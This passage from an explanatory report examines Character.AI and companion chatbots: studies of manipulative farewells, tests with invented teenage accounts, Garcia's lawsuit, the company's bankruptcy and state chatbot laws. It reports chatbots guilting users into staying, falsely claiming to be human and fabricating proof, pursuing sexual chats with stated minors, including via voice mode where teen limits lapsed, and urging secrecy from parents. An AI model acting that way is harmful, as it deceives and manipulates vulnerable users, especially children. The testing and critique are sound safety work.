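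These lines keep people chatting longer, whether or not that is the intention. In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with what they knew was an AI and then said goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted "to say one more thing" before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity explained much of that effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that pushier replies provoked, but enjoyment explained neither.

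De Freitas and colleagues read a sample of 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative farewell. Of these people, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself. People apparently extend ordinary manners to something they know is a program. An extra minute and a half is far from dependence, and the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app. But the researchers assigned the farewells at random, so it's clear, unlike in the surveys, that the chatbot's behaviour caused the difference.

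### Critics and defenders of companionship

James Muldoon and Jul Jeonghyun Parke, in *Cruel Companionship* (2025), argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. The goodbye audit and the user who couldn't bear to let a subscription lapse give their argument some support. Their criticism is stronger than White's in one respect, because it would still apply if every user fully understood what they were talking to.

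Defenders can point to the same body of research. De Freitas, who led the audit, also led the loneliness experiments, from which his team concluded that AI companions could be a cheap way to reach many lonely people. Among the teenagers' posts that Berkane and colleagues collected, 40% mentioned a benefit and 31% a risk. One writer said that regular conversations had greatly improved their depression. In the larger Drexel analysis, one user came to understand their gender better after trying out different pronouns with a chatbot, and another gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt after practising romantic conversations. Several users objected to blanket bans on minors because they would lose something that helped them cope.

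Both sides may be right about different users. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, with good, neutral or bad results. This explanation fits the contrast among Character.AI users, but 30 people's accounts of their own relationships can't establish that it's correct.

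Much of the disagreement is about whether a chatbot adds to a person's human contact or replaces it. The teenager who rehearsed with a chatbot before approaching a crush benefited from it, but the one who felt guilty about approaching someone at school risked losing human contact. Two recent papers suggest that replacement is a serious concern. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, and that reduced contact with people helped explain the link. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that giving up AI made people less lonely and more socially active.

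## Minors on Character.AI and the company's legal responsibility

Much of the legal pressure on Character.AI since White's videos has concerned minors. More than 2.1 million of the company's 21 million US accounts are registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). This is the best public count, and it comes from the company's bankruptcy.

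That is one account in ten, but it isn't a reliable count of children, because some people open several accounts or abandon them. For most of the site's history, the company also relied on users to state their own age, so a child under the US minimum of 13 could enter an earlier birth year, and a 15-year-old could register as an adult.

### Tests with teenagers' accounts

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rated Character.AI's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its April 2025 *AI Risk Assessment* and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. Two doctors from a Stanford mental health lab advised on the assessment. Of the companion platforms Common Sense Media tested, only Character.AI allowed teenagers.

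The company had already put limits on teenagers' accounts, and characters refused many of the testers' prompts. But some testers found that the limits seemed to stop applying when they switched from typing to voice. In one voice conversation, a character was willing to engage in sexual behaviour with an account modelled on a 14-year-old, although the tester had clearly stated that age.

The testers were trying to provoke failures, so their results show what a teenager could reach rather than what a typical one would see. The assessment also states as fact that a chatbot encouraged Setzer to take his own life, but the messages Roose published are more ambiguous.

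In September 2025, two child-safety campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published the results of a larger test, which involved about 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* describes how adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. They chose characters that would appeal to each child and had at least 5,000 interactions. The researchers talked to each character for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five. They then had longer conversations with the 26 characters that offered ideas and asked questions of their own.

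The researchers logged 669 harmful replies, or about one every four and a half minutes.

| Type of harm | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Adult characters told children to hide a romantic relationship from their parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters said they felt abandoned while the child was away |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A character suggested robbing people at knifepoint |
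| Mental health risks | 58 | A character explained how to hide from parents that a child had stopped taking medication |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Characters responded sympathetically to racist ideas |

These numbers don't measure the risk to an ordinary child. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves to see what would happen, and they dropped the duller characters after the first round. They counted each reply separately, so a single romantic scene could add dozens to the total. An adult playing a lonely 13-year-old may also continue a conversation that a real child would find creepy or boring, although a real child might equally be easier to lead. The test does show that characters would carry on sexual conversations with users who had given a child's age both at registration and in the chat, so a company can't blame those conversations on children lying about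 their age.

The test also provides some of the best evidence for White's claim that the bots try hard to pass as human. Some characters told the children they were real people, made up evidence for it and cast doubt on adults who disagreed. After giving medical advice, a dermatologist character told a 13-year-old that it was human. Another character, modelled on the American football player Patrick Mahomes, replied to a 15-year-old whose mother had said it was an AI. The 173 replies in this category also include many other kinds of manipulation, so the total doesn't show how often characters claimed to be human.

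### The legal theory in Garcia's suit

White called such chatbots irresponsible, and Garcia sued to hold the company legally liable as well. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) summarises Garcia's complaint as alleging that a humanlike, emotionally manipulative chatbot drew her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

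To win on product liability, Garcia first had to show that Character.AI was a product. This area of law developed around products such as cars and power tools, and American courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a defective product. She therefore challenged how the company had built the app, including its failure to check users' ages and to provide a way to exclude indecent content.

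She then had to show that these choices made the app unreasonably dangerous. This design defect claim doesn't require that anyone at the company wanted to harm a user, or that the user mistook the chatbot for a person, so it fits Setzer's case better than White's explanation does.

The failure-to-warn claim is separate. A manufacturer must warn people about dangers that it knows or should know about and that they wouldn't easily see themselves. The notice above Setzer's chats warned him against believing the character, but the danger Garcia alleged was dependence on it. A better notice might not have changed his behaviour. One addressed to parents could have made more difference, since Setzer's parents knew nothing about the chats.

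Finally, Garcia had to prove that the defect or the missing warning caused her son's death, which was probably the hardest part. A jury would have had to decide whether he would probably have lived if the company had, for example, barred romantic chats with minors or interrupted his messages about suicide with a crisis line. Proof that he was talking to the character on the night he died would not have been enough. The jury would also have had to decide whether the company could have foreseen such a death, because courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide.

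### The defences and the court's ruling

Character.AI's main argument for dismissing the case was free speech. It compared the chats to songs, films and games, which the First Amendment protects even when a family blames them for a death. It also argued that users have a right to receive the chatbots' words, whether or not a person wrote them. This is a serious argument, because publishers would have good reason to avoid dark subjects if courts could hold them liable whenever fiction upset a vulnerable reader. But a chatbot, unlike a novel, can reply to a particular 14-year-old's message about suicide.

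Character.AI can also argue that it isn't liable for characters its users write, because American law usually protects websites from liability for what their users post. This argument is weaker than it would be for an ordinary forum, since the company's own model generates the replies. It is stronger for the sexual messages that Setzer, or someone using his account, had apparently edited.

The remaining defences concern causation. A defendant could point to Setzer's diagnoses as another explanation for his death. It could also argue that parents are responsible for what a child does on a phone, although the site offered no parental controls.

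Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's case go ahead in May 2025, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Google remained a defendant. Conway wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in it rather than from the ideas or expressions it contained.

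This was a significant but limited defeat for the company. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Conway didn't decide that the app was defective or that it caused the death, and she left the company free to raise its free speech argument again once there was evidence. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling.

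No jury heard the case. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, as did families who had sued in other states. Jones reports that Garcia's case was dismissed in October. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and would put a child's messages on the news for weeks. Because a settlement doesn't determine liability, it remains unclear whether a companion chatbot's maker is legally responsible for a user's suicide. The settlement also ended the chance of an appeal court ruling on the speech question in this case.

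### What the company changed

In October 2024, while the lawsuit was new, the company introduced a crisis pop-up and stronger disclaimers. In December it announced limits on what teenagers could type and what characters could reply. In March 2025 it added a weekly email that told parents how long their child had spent on the site and with which characters, but not what anyone had said. The teenager had to enter the parent's address, and ParentsTogether Action found that the option wasn't part of setting up an account.

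Both tests with teenagers' accounts came after the December limits, so those limits were not enough. In October 2025 the company announced that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s, and it did so by late November, after first capping their chats at two hours a day. It also promised new checks on users' ages. Teenagers could still use other features, such as stories with a menu of choices. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its changes "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors'.

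The ban was close to what the critics had asked for. Common Sense Media and ParentsTogether Action had both concluded that the site wasn't safe for anyone under 18, and some of its own users had wanted it restricted to adults even before the lawsuit. Some of the teenagers in the Drexel research disagreed, and they may have a point about users who were already attached when the ban came. But it would be hard to defend keeping the service open to 13-year-olds for that reason after what the two tests found.

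The ban addresses minors' exposure more directly than any label could, but it only protects children whom the company recognises as minors.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

State officials continued to press Character.AI after the ban, and Kentucky sued the company in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, accuses the company of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. According to Jones, the state also alleges that the company failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13, then used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

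These are allegations. Oberoi's failure to reproduce the self-harm replies in October 2026 is some evidence that the product improved, but the complaint is about how it worked before. The company acknowledges in its documentation that it uses people's conversations to train its models. Whether it did so unlawfully with children's conversations is for the court to decide.

Kentucky's case has one advantage over a family's because, under consumer protection law, the state can seek penalties for misleading the public without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death.

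### Bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai*. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reported that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

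Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company's filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without the legal costs of the lawsuits, because running the chatbots cost far more than they earned.

The company then put its platform up for sale, including users' conversations. On 14 November it chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder offered to pay $10 million and assume some liabilities. The company asked the court to keep its financial backer's name confidential, saying that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy.

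The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed terms of the sale, arguing that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data. The sale covered chats, IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The company had promised users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The officials wanted the court to reject the terms and, at a minimum, to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

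This dispute adds a privacy concern to White's complaint about bots that pose as professionals. People had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, as they might tell a real clinician. These conversations became an asset in a bankruptcy, whereas a clinician's notes are subject to strict confidentiality rules.

Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Faisal identifies the owner of Smirks and Pangs as Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that adults' chats would move with the platform so that they could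 keep using their accounts, but that under-18 users' accounts and associated data would not transfer. The court scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

The exclusion meets the states' most urgent demand, but it may leave gaps. Someone who joined at 15 in 2023 is now an adult, and the company's announcement doesn't say what will happen to the chats that person wrote as a child. The company would presumably also transfer the data of minors it still believes to be adults. Jones adds that deleting a child's conversations doesn't remove whatever a model has already learned from them. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly collected data, in one case data collected from children. Jones wants the bankruptcy court to consider the same remedy.

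The sale also affects who will be responsible for past harm. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company sought to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. People with unresolved claims may therefore have to compete with other creditors for what remains of the old company.

### Laws on companion chatbots

The states also argued in the filing Hong quotes that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that "companion-chatbot laws require". Almost no such laws existed when White made his videos. Four state laws now in force come closest to addressing his complaints.

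| Law | In force since | Main requirement | White's complaint it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's therapy law | August 2025 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional | Bots offer "legitimate professional help" |
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Tell users that they aren't talking to a human, and refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Bots convince users that they are human |
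| California's Senate Bill 243 | January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, have a plan for suicidal users, and protect known minors from sexual content | Bots convince users that they are human, and companies behave irresponsibly |
| California's Assembly Bill 489 | January 2026 | No AI that implies it holds a healthcare licence | Bots pose as professionals |

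Senate Bill 243 goes furthest in making companies legally responsible. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without having to persuade a judge that an app is a product. They would still have to show that the violation caused the injury.

The disclosure rules are less demanding than they look. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California requires companies to remind users they know are minors every three hours, and to suggest a break. Only the suggestion to take a break is aimed at heavy use. Character.AI reported that its average user spent about an hour a day on the service, so many people would never reach the second notice. Both states require a notice from the company, but Character.AI already displayed one under every chat while its characters contradicted it.

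The crisis requirements could matter more, if companies follow them. Liao and colleagues ran their tests after both states' rules took effect, and the companion apps still rarely made crisis referrals. Most of that team works in Singapore, and the apps may behave differently for users in New York or California. A regulator in either state could check by repeating the tests there.
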